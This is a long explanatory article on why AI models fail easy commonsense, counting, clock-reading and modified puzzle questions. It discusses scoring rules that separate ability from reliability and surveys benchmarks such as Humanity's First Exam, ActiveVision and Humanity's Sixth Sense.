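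The researchers define selectivity as the first column minus the second. It is 1 for a model that always follows the condition and 0 for one that ignores it, including one that always drives. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.82 because, although it never missed a condition that applied, it sometimes acted on conditions that were absent. Human raters scored 0.87, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher, by a small margin. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.

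By mid-2026, the best models therefore handled questions like the car-wash one well, but others still failed close variants of it. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the ten models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Adding a clause that stated the missing fact, for example that the couch was too heavy to carry, raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points compared with an irrelevant clause of the same length. For stronger models, the gain was at most seven points. General instructions such as "think step by step" did little. Of the twelve combinations of three instructions and four models, only one reliably improved selectivity, by four points. Another instruction, to imagine that the most obvious place or resource was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 apply absent conditions 31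 points more often.

A prompt can look like a remedy when it has only made a model more cautious. Jo's test of a four-step instruction doesn't rule this out, because driving was the right answer in every trial. Wu and colleagues found that models caught many more impossible tasks when told to check first whether a task was feasible, but their result has the same limitation because every task in their benchmark was impossible.

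### Is it a trick question?

People also get the question wrong. Opper had Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, ask 10,000 people the same forced-choice question, and 71.5% said "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better. Careless tapping is unlikely to explain all the wrong answers, because 57% of participants would have had to tap at random if everyone else chose driving. More probably, a fair number of people read the question and still chose walking because the distance was short.

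Wunderlich remarks that GPT-5, at seven out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person. However, GPT-5's score describes how one model's answers vary between attempts. The human score describes how people differ from one another, and someone who said "drive" once might well say it every time.

The usual defence of the models is that nobody would ask this question in earnest. The philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation explains why this defence has force. *Logic and Conversation* (1975) argues that people talk on the assumption that others are cooperating by saying as much as is needed, believing what they say, staying relevant and being clear. Listeners use this assumption to fill in what a speaker leaves out. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The driver can infer that the garage is probably open,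 since the remark would otherwise be pointless.

By the same logic, a listener assumes that a question is worth asking. If the car obviously has to go to the car wash, there is nothing to decide, so a charitable listener might look for a situation in which walking makes sense, such as the car already being there. But Grice's account also supports the ordinary reading. *The Car Wash Test* argues that speakers mention unusual circumstances, so a listener should assume that the car is with its owner and fit to drive. The post also describes an earlier version on Reddit that is ambiguous because it gives the distance from home without saying that anyone wants to wash a car.

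Models have trouble with unspoken meaning in general. According to *DRInQ* (2026), a study of what people imply by asking questions, tests of how models handle implied meaning consistently find that they fall back on literal readings. A literal reading of "Don't you feel cold?", for example, misses that it may be a request to shut the window.

There is little evidence, though, that the models recommended walking because they thought the car was somewhere else. Jo estimates that about 70% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers considered only distance, and another 20% added reasons such as saving fuel. Only about 10% acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash, but still recommended walking. Even when told that the car was in the driveway, the model was wrong 14 times out of 20.

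A person who follows the advice to walk arrives without the car, whatever their motive for asking. A helpful adviser has to consider the goal, and can cover the doubtful case by briefly advising the person to drive unless the car is already there. Danilevsky herself says that such challenges test the understanding of a user's intent, though she sees little point in murky questions that would mislead a person too. That criticism doesn't apply to the questions about tyres and furniture. They read like ordinary requests, and the raters who checked Li and colleagues' pairs found them easy.

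People make a similar mistake on a problem from a short test that the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs five cents and the bat $1.05. Daniel Kahneman later reported that more than half of the students who tried the problem at Harvard, MIT and Princeton got it wrong. They could do the algebra, but they accepted the answer the numbers brought to mind without checking it.

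Claude Sonnet 4.5 likewise corrected itself when prompted to check. When it answered the bare question wrongly, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model changed its advice in 95% of cases. That follow-up gives away most of the solution, so the result is weaker evidence of self-correction than the same result after a neutral "Are you sure?" would have been. The comparison with the bat-and-ball problem is also limited, because people get that problem wrong through a calculation error, while models get the car wash question wrong by missing something that people learn from daily life.

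### Competence and performance

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should borrow the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Firestone argued that a machine's strange mistake may likewise come from the conditions of the test, and that a fair comparison puts people and machines under similar constraints.

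Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the common sense they need but fail to apply it. Each of the 1,145 tasks in their benchmark includes an impossible step, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, hidden among figures and procedures. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models tested, avoided the trap in only 55% of cases. That rate doesn't represent everyday use, because the researchers selected tasks that models had failed. They then took replies in which any of four models had noticed the problem but carried out the task anyway, and asked about the underlying fact on its own. More than 90% of the new replies were correct.

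That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model whose reply already mentioned the problem has very likely learned the relevant fact. The researchers did not ask the same questions after replies that missed the problem entirely, which made up between 29% and 60% of the four models' answers.

Jo's first experiment is better evidence of hidden competence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from no right answers to 17 in 20 when given an instruction that didn't mention cars, so it must already have had the knowledge it needed. This also counts against Wunderlich's suggestion that the right answer "isn't accessible" to models that missed it ten times out of ten, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of them. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-8B, because none of Jo's prompts helped it much.

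To answer the question, a model must both have the knowledge that a car must be at the car wash and recognise, without help, that this fact is relevant. Jo connects the difficulty of recognising relevance with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons about an action needs some way to tell which of the countless unstated facts bear on it, and even a complete store of facts would not provide one. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did lack a competence in February 2026, because it had enough knowledge about cars but could not reliably use it without being prompted.

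## Do models lack the ability, or fail to use it every time?

GPT-5 chose driving to the car wash in seven of ten runs, so a test with one run per question would have marked it right or wrong by luck. Repeating the question is more informative, but the result depends on the scoring rule. A model can score nearly perfectly if it needs to be right only once per question, yet get a mediocre score if it must be right every time.

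### Three ways to score an answer

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of answering a particular question correctly, and that its attempts are independent. Then:

pass@1 = *p*

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

Pass@1 is the chance that a model is right on a single attempt, pass@*k* the chance that it is right at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^*k* the chance that it is right on all *k*. If the model is right only some of the time, the gap between pass@*k* and pass^*k* grows quickly as *k* increases.

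| Right on one attempt | At least once in 4 | All 4 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 18.5% |
| 97.8% | over 99.99% | 91.5% | 70.1% |
| 99.5% | over 99.99% | 98.0% | 92.3% |

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, and *p*, the chance of a correct answer on one attempt, differs from one question to the next. Two models can both score 50% even if one is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest, while the other has an even chance on every question. With four attempts per question, the first model still scores 50%, whether one success is enough or all four attempts must succeed. The second scores 94% if one success is enough and 6% if all four must succeed.

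Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot separate these two kinds of model. They propose measuring consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, which is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. A model that fails every task every time also gets 1, because the measure doesn't depend on whether the model is right.

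Real models differ in this way too. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested more than twenty models, most of them small, on several wordings of the same questions. They compared 118 pairs of models with average scores within two points of each other. In about half the pairs, one model did better when one success in five was enough, and the other did better when all five had to succeed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, had almost the same average, but the older model was 10.0 points ahead when all five had to succeed and 9.3 points behind when one was enough.

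Most exams report pass@1, which matches how people sit exams and costs a fraction of what repeated runs cost. The last few errors on an easy test also attract less interest. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability*, blame the habit of discarding a benchmark once scores are high, which is when the remaining errors would start to show how dependable a model is. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists AIME 2025 as a "legacy" test.

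The lenient score, pass@k, suits work in which wrong answers are easy to spot. A programmer with good tests can let a model try ten times and keep the version that passes. Someone who asks a model to read a sign or add up a bill usually can't check the answer without doing the task themselves, so they need every answer to be right. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, a companion website to Rabanser and colleagues' work, similarly distinguishes assistance from automation. Moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose work a person reviews, but the site calls 90% success with unpredictable failures unacceptable for customer service or database management.

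Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, a 35-step task will fail more often than not, and at 96% so will a 17-step task.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026 to measure what a model gets right every time. Kelly and colleagues call this the reliability floor and contrast it with the capability ceiling, which is what a model can get right at least once.

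The 544 prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 79 families include images and 57 use only text. Among the text families, 13 test whether a model can follow an instruction that goes against its usual way of writing, and eight test whether it can manipulate symbols by a fixed rule while ignoring their meaning. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private.

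Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. Each model answered every prompt six times, with no system prompt, web search or code, according to Faisal (2026), *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. A model passes a family only if all 16 answers are right, four for each of the family's four prompts.

There is a standard way to get a four-attempt score from six samples, which Faghih and colleagues also use. If *c* of *m* samples are right, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of *k* samples that contain no error:

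pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With six samples and *k* = 4, a prompt scores 1 if all six are right, 1/3 if five are right, 1/15 if four are right and 0 otherwise. The matching estimate for pass@4 is 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*), which already reaches 1 when three of the six are right. A single slip in six therefore costs a prompt two-thirds of its strict score and none of its lenient one.

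The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one attempt and solved every family at least once. Under the strict rule they averaged 85.8%, and Kelly and colleagues report a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on one attempt and 92.4% under the strict rule. Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest of the five, scored 80.5% under the strict rule and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, by Faisal's account.

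Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest on HLE-Diamond's expert questions in the same month, but at least five models were more reliable on elementary prompts. The weakest of the 18 models passed only 18.6% of families under the strict rule, but it solved more than 98% of them at least once.

These percentages count families of questions, and a model must give 16 right answers to pass a family. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, treats families as single questions when reporting that the best model gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong. Astra gets about one in 45 single answers wrong.

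With only 136 families, each one is worth 0.7 points. By a simple calculation, the 95% margin of error is about 4 or 5 points for Astra and 7 for Carbon. Astra leads Carbon by 12 points, or about 16 families, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance. Carbon leads Claude Fable 5.2 by about nine families, and a new set of prompts could well reverse their order.

### How the errors cluster

If Astra had the same 97.8% chance of being right on every prompt, it would get 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time:

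0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70

It actually scored 92.4%. With evenly spread errors, it would need 99.5% accuracy on each answer to reach that figure. The other leading models show the same pattern. A model at 96%, the bottom of the top five's range, would pass 52% of families if its errors were evenly spread, but the lowest strict score among the five was 80.5%. So the errors must be concentrated in a small number of prompts, leaving the great majority of families with no errors.

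The errors also cluster within families. Astra's 2.2% error rate is equivalent to getting 12 of the 544 prompts wrong every time. If those 12 prompts belonged to 12 different families, the strict score could be at most 124 out of 136, or 91.2%. Spreading the same errors over more families would lower it further. The actual score is higher, so some families must contain errors on two or more of their four prompts.

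The figures would fit if 24 prompts were each right in three of six samples and every other prompt were right every time. That would make 72 wrong answers out of 3,264, or 2.2%. If the 24 prompts were in ten or eleven families, the strict score would be between 91.9% and 92.6%, and every family would still count as solved at least once. The real pattern is surely messier, but it can't be very different.

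In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found much the same thing in arithmetic. They changed the names and numbers in word problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school mathematics, to produce about 100,000 versions of each problem. Three small models answered nearly all of these versions correctly. Their failures were systematic, and in each of three examples a single value in the problem accounted for more than 80% of them.

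One of those problems concerns a juggler with 168 balls. Half are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue, so there are 24 blue golf balls. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at low reasoning effort, correctly worked out that there were 84 golf balls but then gave 2/7 of 84 as 12. Problems with the fraction 2/7 produced 82% of its failures on this template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed on a problem about teaspoons of sugar and cups of water when the ratio had only one cup, because it converted the cup into teaspoons, which the problem did not require.

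### Slips and systematic errors

Knowing that errors cluster helps in choosing a remedy, because random slips and systematic errors need different ones. One remedy for slips is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. If a model is right 80% of the time on some prompt, the majority of five answers is right about 94% of the time. But if it is right only 30% of the time and its wrong answers agree, the majority is right just 16% of the time. Voting therefore lowers accuracy on the prompts that cause most of the failures. Kim and colleagues found that the more answers they pooled, the more the remaining failures gathered on a few values.

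Getting the same answer twice is only limited evidence that the answer is correct. Disagreement between runs is more informative. When a model gets a prompt right half the time, two runs will often differ, and a program can send those cases to a person.

Because the errors cluster in ten or eleven families, a developer has a short list to investigate. If they were thinly spread, there would be little to examine except the randomness of sampling. When several variants in a family fail, the cause is more likely to be a missing or unreliable skill than something odd about one picture or sentence. The developer should also check the questions. Wrong official answers are unlikely to explain many of the failures, since the top five models matched the official answers at least once in every family. Ambiguous questions could explain some, because a model that interprets a question differently from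 run to run would produce this mix of right and wrong answers.

Repeating one prompt word for word also overstates how consistent a model is. Faghih and colleagues compared repetition with rewording in four older models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B. Each model answered seven wordings of every question, five times per wording. On TruthfulQA, which has many questions that invite popular misconceptions, two answers from Qwen3-8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Answers also differed more often across wordings than within one wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

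With five attempts, using five wordings instead of one raised the chance of at least one success by 1 to 10 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by up to 11. People rarely phrase a request exactly as a benchmark does, so scores from repeating an identical prompt overstate how reliable models will be for them. This is a good argument for grouping question variants into families, as Humanity's First Exam does. But its variants also change objects and layout, so a model may fail a family only because one picture is harder than the others.

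### The effect of more reasoning

If a model has an ability but sometimes fails to use it, more time to reason should help. Kelly and colleagues found that more reasoning brought far larger gains on text and symbolic tasks than on visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That fits the idea that many of the text failures are lapses, which a model can correct by working through the steps. Longer reasoning may help little when a model has misread a picture, because the reasoning builds on the misreading.

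Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. Faghih and colleagues turned on thinking mode in several Qwen3 models and found that the average MMLU score fell by three points. The models became more dependable on 25% of the questions and less dependable on 32%, and the share of questions they answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. These models are much weaker than the ones at the top of Humanity's Last Exam, so the result is weak evidence against current frontier models, but it shows that an average can hide large changes in both directions on individual questions.

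Princeton University's results come from agents, models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, though their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task. The result may also be partly due to the measure, which counts a model as consistent if it fails a task every time, as a small model does when it can't do the task at all.

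### How much ability one success shows

The top five models solved every family at least once, so for most of the prompts it is fair to conclude that they have the ability and don't always use it. That conclusion is less secure for the few prompts on which errors cluster, because a model can also be right by luck. For example, if 3, 4 and 5 all look like plausible answers to a counting question, a model that picks one of them at random has an 80% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. That chance rises with more attempts, which makes a single success weaker evidence of ability.

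A model that gets a prompt right half the time falls between lacking the ability and using it every time. A person who counts the mugs in a picture correctly on every other try has some ability to count, but most people would say that the person can't yet do it properly. The difference between the lenient and strict scores shows how much of a benchmark the model can get right but doesn't get right every time.

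On harder material, models sometimes lack the ability and sometimes have it but don't use it every time. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) contains 161 questions about scientific images, such as reading the weight of a protein from a laboratory gel. Each model had three attempts at every question and, unlike in Humanity's First Exam, could run code and enlarge the images. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved around three-quarters of the questions at least once, but GPT-6 Astra was right on all three attempts for 63% of the questions, and Kimi for only 45%.

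On about a quarter of the questions, neither model found the answer in any of three attempts. Kimi answered another 30% or so correctly only some of the time, compared with about 12% for GPT-6 Astra. With so few attempts, though, the models may be able to answer some of the questions they always missed, but only rarely.

On the elementary prompts of Humanity's First Exam, failures clearly come more from unreliability than from lack of ability. Even the weakest model could solve nearly every family of prompts some of the time. But the benchmark can't detect very rare failures. A model with no errors in 3,264 answers might still fail about once in a thousand. Kim and colleagues calculate that ordinary sampling would take ten million answers to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value. They reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of up to 156 by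 concentrating on the values that had already caused errors.

### Comparison with people

People also get some of these prompts wrong. Faisal reports that four human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt at the seed questions. The top five models all scored higher on one attempt at the full set. If anything, the human figure is too high, because a seed question was kept only if at least three of the four raters got it right.

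A strict human score would be a better comparison for Astra's 92.4%. If people's errors were evenly spread, a person who is right 90.8% of the time would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only 21% of the time. But people's errors probably cluster too, and some of the raters' mistakes may have been slips of attention they would have caught on a second look. Without repeated human answers to whole families, we can't tell whether the best models are more or less dependable than a careful person.

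The strict score is also a weak measure of common sense. The 16 commonsense prompts make up only four of the 136 families, and two more families test cause and effect. A model could fail all four commonsense families and still score 97% under the strict rule, higher than any model has reached.

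## Why do simple pictures defeat models that excel at mathematics?

Kelly and colleagues count 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam as misread pictures. Rojas reports that misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Although more than half of the prompts include pictures, the error rate on those prompts must still have been at least about twice the rate on text prompts.

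One of the public questions shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. A model that makes out most of a word can use its knowledge of spelling to fill in the rest, but it can get the colours only from the picture.

### How a picture reaches a language model

An AIME problem is text, so the model receives every number in it exactly, but it usually receives a picture as a summary. In the common design for open models, software cuts the picture into a grid of small squares called patches. A separate network, the image encoder, then turns the patches into vectors, lists of numbers describing what each patch contains and how it relates to the others. A small connecting network converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for tokens, and the model processes them together with the question.

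Every vector adds to the computation needed for an answer, so developers limit how many they use. Qwen2-VL, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2024, splits a picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and merges each two-by-two block of patches into one vector. A picture 1,120 pixels wide and 840 pixels high becomes 40 × 30 = 1,200 vectors, each covering a square of 28 by 28 pixels. The leading companies publish little about how their newest models encode pictures, so the details may differ in those models.

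The vector for a patch of the image may record that the patch contains the tip of a clock hand, but not exactly where the tip is. The number of objects can also get lost, because a mug that covers several patches affects several vectors, and two mugs that touch may share one. Connections are even harder to capture, because whether two ends belong to the same rope depends on every crossing between them, and no single patch shows all the crossings.

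The encoder's training also affects which details of a picture it keeps. Many encoders learn by matching pictures to captions, and captions seldom mention which way a dog is facing. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024) found that CLIP, a widely used encoder trained this way, turned some pairs of pictures that people could easily tell apart into nearly identical vectors.

### Reasoning without a second look

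After encoding, the picture can influence the answer only through the vectors. If *E*(*x*) stands for the vectors that picture *x* produces, then

*P*(answer | *x*, question) = *P*(answer | *E*(*x*), question)

however much text the model writes first. Suppose two pictures produce the same vectors but need different answers. The model's chances of being right on the two then add up to at most 100%, so it can't average better than 50%, and more reasoning cannot change that.

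In practice, two different pictures rarely produce exactly the same vectors, so the encoder more often records a detail weakly than loses it. The language model may also fail to use detail that the encoder has kept. In *Vision Language Models Are Blind* (2024), Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked models simple questions, such as whether two circles overlap. Simple classifiers trained on the encoders' output could answer such questions, but the language models often got them wrong.

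Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Exam for Active Observers* that a model could in principle shift its attention among the vectors as it reasons, much as a person looks back at a picture. They built the benchmark ActiveVision, released in July 2026, to test whether models do this. It has 17 tasks with five pictures each, for a total of 85 items. The tasks include counting the closed loops in a tangle, identifying the labels a rope passes on its way to the far end, and counting the patches of cloth that match a template. A program draws each figure, so the right answer is known, and an image generator then redraws it to look like a photograph.

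GPT-5.5 did best of the six models, with nine of the 85 items right (10.6%). Claude Fable 5 got three right (3.5%). Three people averaged 96.1%, so the redrawing can't have spoiled many of the answers. They took about 34 seconds per item, so the tasks are easy for people but not instant. With so few items, the differences between models mean little, but the gap between people and these models is far too large to be due to chance. The results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

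More reasoning barely helped. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting lifted its score from 2.4% to 10.6%, but cost nearly a hundred times as much per item. With reasoning off, the model scored 2.4% whether or not it received the pictures with the questions. Claude Fable 5 did no better at a setting that cost 31 times as much as its cheapest.

The models tended to undercount, and missed a larger share of the objects as the number of objects grew. When following a path, they usually went wrong within the first step or two, and none of the 18 test runs produced a completely correct path. On two tasks that asked for differences between panels, GPT-5.5 without reasoning missed 73% of the real differences and reported a difference in 21% of the identical panels. At medium reasoning effort and above, it missed every real difference and reported no false ones. With more reasoning,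 the model seems to have stopped guessing and defaulted to reporting no difference, though the two tasks have only ten items in total.

### Reading a clock

Reading an analogue clock takes very little arithmetic. Measured clockwise from 12, the hands at *h* hours and *m* minutes stand at these angles:

hour hand = 30*h* + *m*/2 degrees

minute hand = 6*m* degrees

At 2:50 the hour hand is at 85° and the minute hand at 300°. A model that confuses the two hands will read about 10:14. It could catch the error by calculating that the hour hand would be at 307° at 10:14, not 300°, but only if it can measure the angles precisely enough to detect a 7° difference.

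ClockBench tests clock reading with 180 clock designs and 720 questions, according to VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*. The Decoder reported that when the benchmark came out in 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, while people read 89.1%. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, part of its 2026 AI Index, gives 50.6% for GPT-5.4 at high effort and about 90% for people. It contrasts the clock result with Gemini Deep Think's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Because these are different models, the contrast describes the field rather than any one system. It fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception can be harder to automate than calculation.

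On an earlier leaderboard, two models built to reason at length scored lower than their counterparts. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* lists the "Instruct" version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL at 39.4% and its "Thinking" version at 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8% and GPT-5 at high effort 11.1%. The versions may differ in training as well as in how long they reason, so these figures don't prove that reasoning lowers scores.

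Many models answer "10:10" whatever time the clock shows. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), a study of how models read measuring instruments, suggests that they learn this from training pictures, since advertisements often show clocks set to that time. When a model can't read the hands, it is most likely to give the most familiar time, much as walking was the default answer to the car wash question.

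### Pictures that require inference

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to common sense. Scale AI and Elorian, a company that develops visual AI, released the benchmark in October 2026, with 288 questions about images and 234 about videos. A typical question asks whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. The models answer in their own words, and another model marks an answer correct only if it meets every point on a list written by people.

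GPT-6 Astra did best of the 25 models tested, scoring 53.6% at its highest reasoning effort, while a group of 20 people scored 93.1%. By late October, Scale Labs listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%, but its lead over GPT-6 Astra was well within the margin of error. The models rely on the pictures, since GPT-6 Astra scored only 6.6% without them.

The human score is probably somewhat inflated, because reviewers kept only 15% of the draft questions and all had to agree on each answer. Some answers are still debatable. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a painting of a traveller with two dogs and asks from which side of the frame he entered. The official answer is the bottom edge. Three leading models each said "the lower-left side" on all three attempts, which looks like a near miss. For questions about people's intentions, Guo and colleagues treat the scores as agreement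 with their annotators, not as the truth about the people shown. Even so, a few doubtful answers can't explain a gap of nearly 40 points.

### Looking again with tools

A model that can crop a picture can encode part of it again in more detail. If it enlarges a ninth of the picture to full size, that part gets nine times as many vectors as before. This can recover steam or lettering that the first encoding blurred, if the original pixels show it. A model that can write code can also measure angles or count separate areas of colour without relying on the encoder.

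Both benchmarks tested models with such tools. The table shows scores on all 85 ActiveVision items and on a subset of 388 questions from Humanity's Sixth Sense.

| Model | Benchmark | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | ActiveVision | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ActiveVision | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | ActiveVision | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Humanity's Sixth Sense | 30.8% | 51.3% |
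| Claude Fable 5.1 | Humanity's Sixth Sense | 41.2% | 57.7% |

Tools helped far more than longer reasoning had on ActiveVision, especially for comparing shapes. But none of the three models solved any of the tangles of loops, and each item took 12 to 15 minutes. The models also failed to notice when their code had gone wrong. In one maze, the code mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor and drew a route through it, and the model accepted the route even though it could see the drawing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that code can't fully replace looking, because someone still has to look at the result.

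On Humanity's Sixth Sense, tools reduced some kinds of error more than others. Across the four combinations of model and software tested, Guo and colleagues counted 154 failures caused by a missed visual cue without tools and 110 with them. Mistakes about depth, such as assuming that two things that overlap in the picture are lined up in space, hardly changed, from 102 to 101. Enlarging a flat picture makes its details easier to see but doesn't add information about depth.

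More visual input helped with videos as well. GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points when it received up to 500 frames of each video instead of 10. More reasoning also generally helped on this benchmark, but less predictably. On questions about what had happened before the scene, GPT-6 Astra gained 16 points between medium and high effort, then lost 14 at the next setting.

Google DeepMind tested models on Humanity's First Exam without letting them run code. Some of the visual errors would probably disappear if the models could use code to enlarge the pictures. Whether a chatbot can do this with an uploaded photograph depends on the app and its settings.

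### Are these failures of common sense?

A model that miscounts the mugs without steam has usually misread the picture, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the knowledge it needed when it advised walking to the car wash, but failed to apply it. The two mistakes look equally foolish, but they need different fixes. Telling Claude to state the task first corrected most of its answers, but that instruction would not make faint steam easier to see.

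Humanity's Sixth Sense shows how hard it can be to separate perception from inference. Its reviewers rejected any question that a close-up would make obvious, so that every remaining question would require inference. Even so, Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of the failures to perception, 41% to inferring what the picture did not show, and only 5% to faulty logic. They classified missed visual cues, which caused 21% of the failures, as inference failures. Counting them as perception failures instead would raise perception's share to 74% and lower inference's to 20%.

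In one of Elorian's examples, models must work out which way the wind is blowing a striped flag. The correct answer is towards the camera, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered from right to left, three times out of three. The mistake may well have been about which way the cloth was pointing, not about whether flags stream downwind. Another example shows horses pulling a plough, and the question is whether the chains are bearing its weight. The same models answered that the chains hung slack, but they were taut. Their answer would have been sensible if the chains had been slack.

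A simple way to find the cause is to replace the picture with an accurate description. If a model gives the correct time once it has the angles of the hands, its problem was seeing the clock. If it is given the fact that the chains are taut and still answers that they carry no load, it has failed to draw an everyday inference. The description has to leave out the conclusion, or it will give away the answer. For the flag, it could include that the cloth extends from the pole towards the camera, but not where the wind is coming from.

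## Do models solve mathematics by recalling familiar solutions?

Even when a problem is all text, a model can go wrong by solving a different problem from the one it was given. The recall hypothesis predicts this mistake because it holds that a model matches each problem to a type that was common in its training data, then applies the usual method for that type. The model would therefore do well on standard problems but fail when a small change makes the usual method wrong.

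A narrower claim is that models have memorised the answers to particular test questions. This requires the questions or answers to have been in the training data, which researchers call contamination. Recalling a method doesn't require contamination, because a model can learn the method from thousands of other problems and apply it to a new one.

To test either claim, researchers alter a known problem and compare the scores:

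gap = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the altered versions

If only a problem's names and numbers change, the old method still works, so a large gap between scores on the original and altered versions suggests that the model had learned the particular question. If the change makes the old method fail, a large gap suggests that the model used it anyway. But the gap could arise because the altered problem is harder, so the most informative changes make the problem easier. The wrong answers are also informative, because a model running the old method should give the old problem's answer.

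### Early experiments

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models familiar tasks with one assumption changed, such as addition in base nine instead of base ten. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine, because 7 + 2 leaves 0 and carries 1, and then 2 + 6 + 1 does the same. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base ten but made many more mistakes in base nine. It still did much better than guessing, so it had learned more than a table of base-ten sums.

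A year later, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 primary-school problems from GSM8K into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Their paper, *GSM-Symbolic*, reports that most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions, though GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores much more, by 17.5 points for o1-preview and about 65 for the worst-affected model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones.

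A pupil might also subtract the five kiwis, because the numbers in a school problem are normally needed to solve it. The result for changed numbers is also out of date, since even the small models that Kim and colleagues tested solved nearly all the numerical versions of their problems.

### Puzzles whose usual solution no longer applies

In the classic river-crossing puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that carries him and only one of them at a time. If he leaves the wolf with the goat, or the goat with the cabbage, one will eat the other. The solution takes seven crossings. He takes the goat over, returns alone, takes the wolf over, brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over, returns alone and takes the goat over again.

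In *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (2024), Sean Williams and James Huckle gave the farmer in the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle a boat with three secure, separate compartments and asked how he could get everything across the river efficiently. He can put one item in each compartment and cross once. Models typically gave the puzzle's standard seven-crossing solution, including the trip that brings the goat back. That solution keeps everything uneaten, but six of the crossings are unnecessary.

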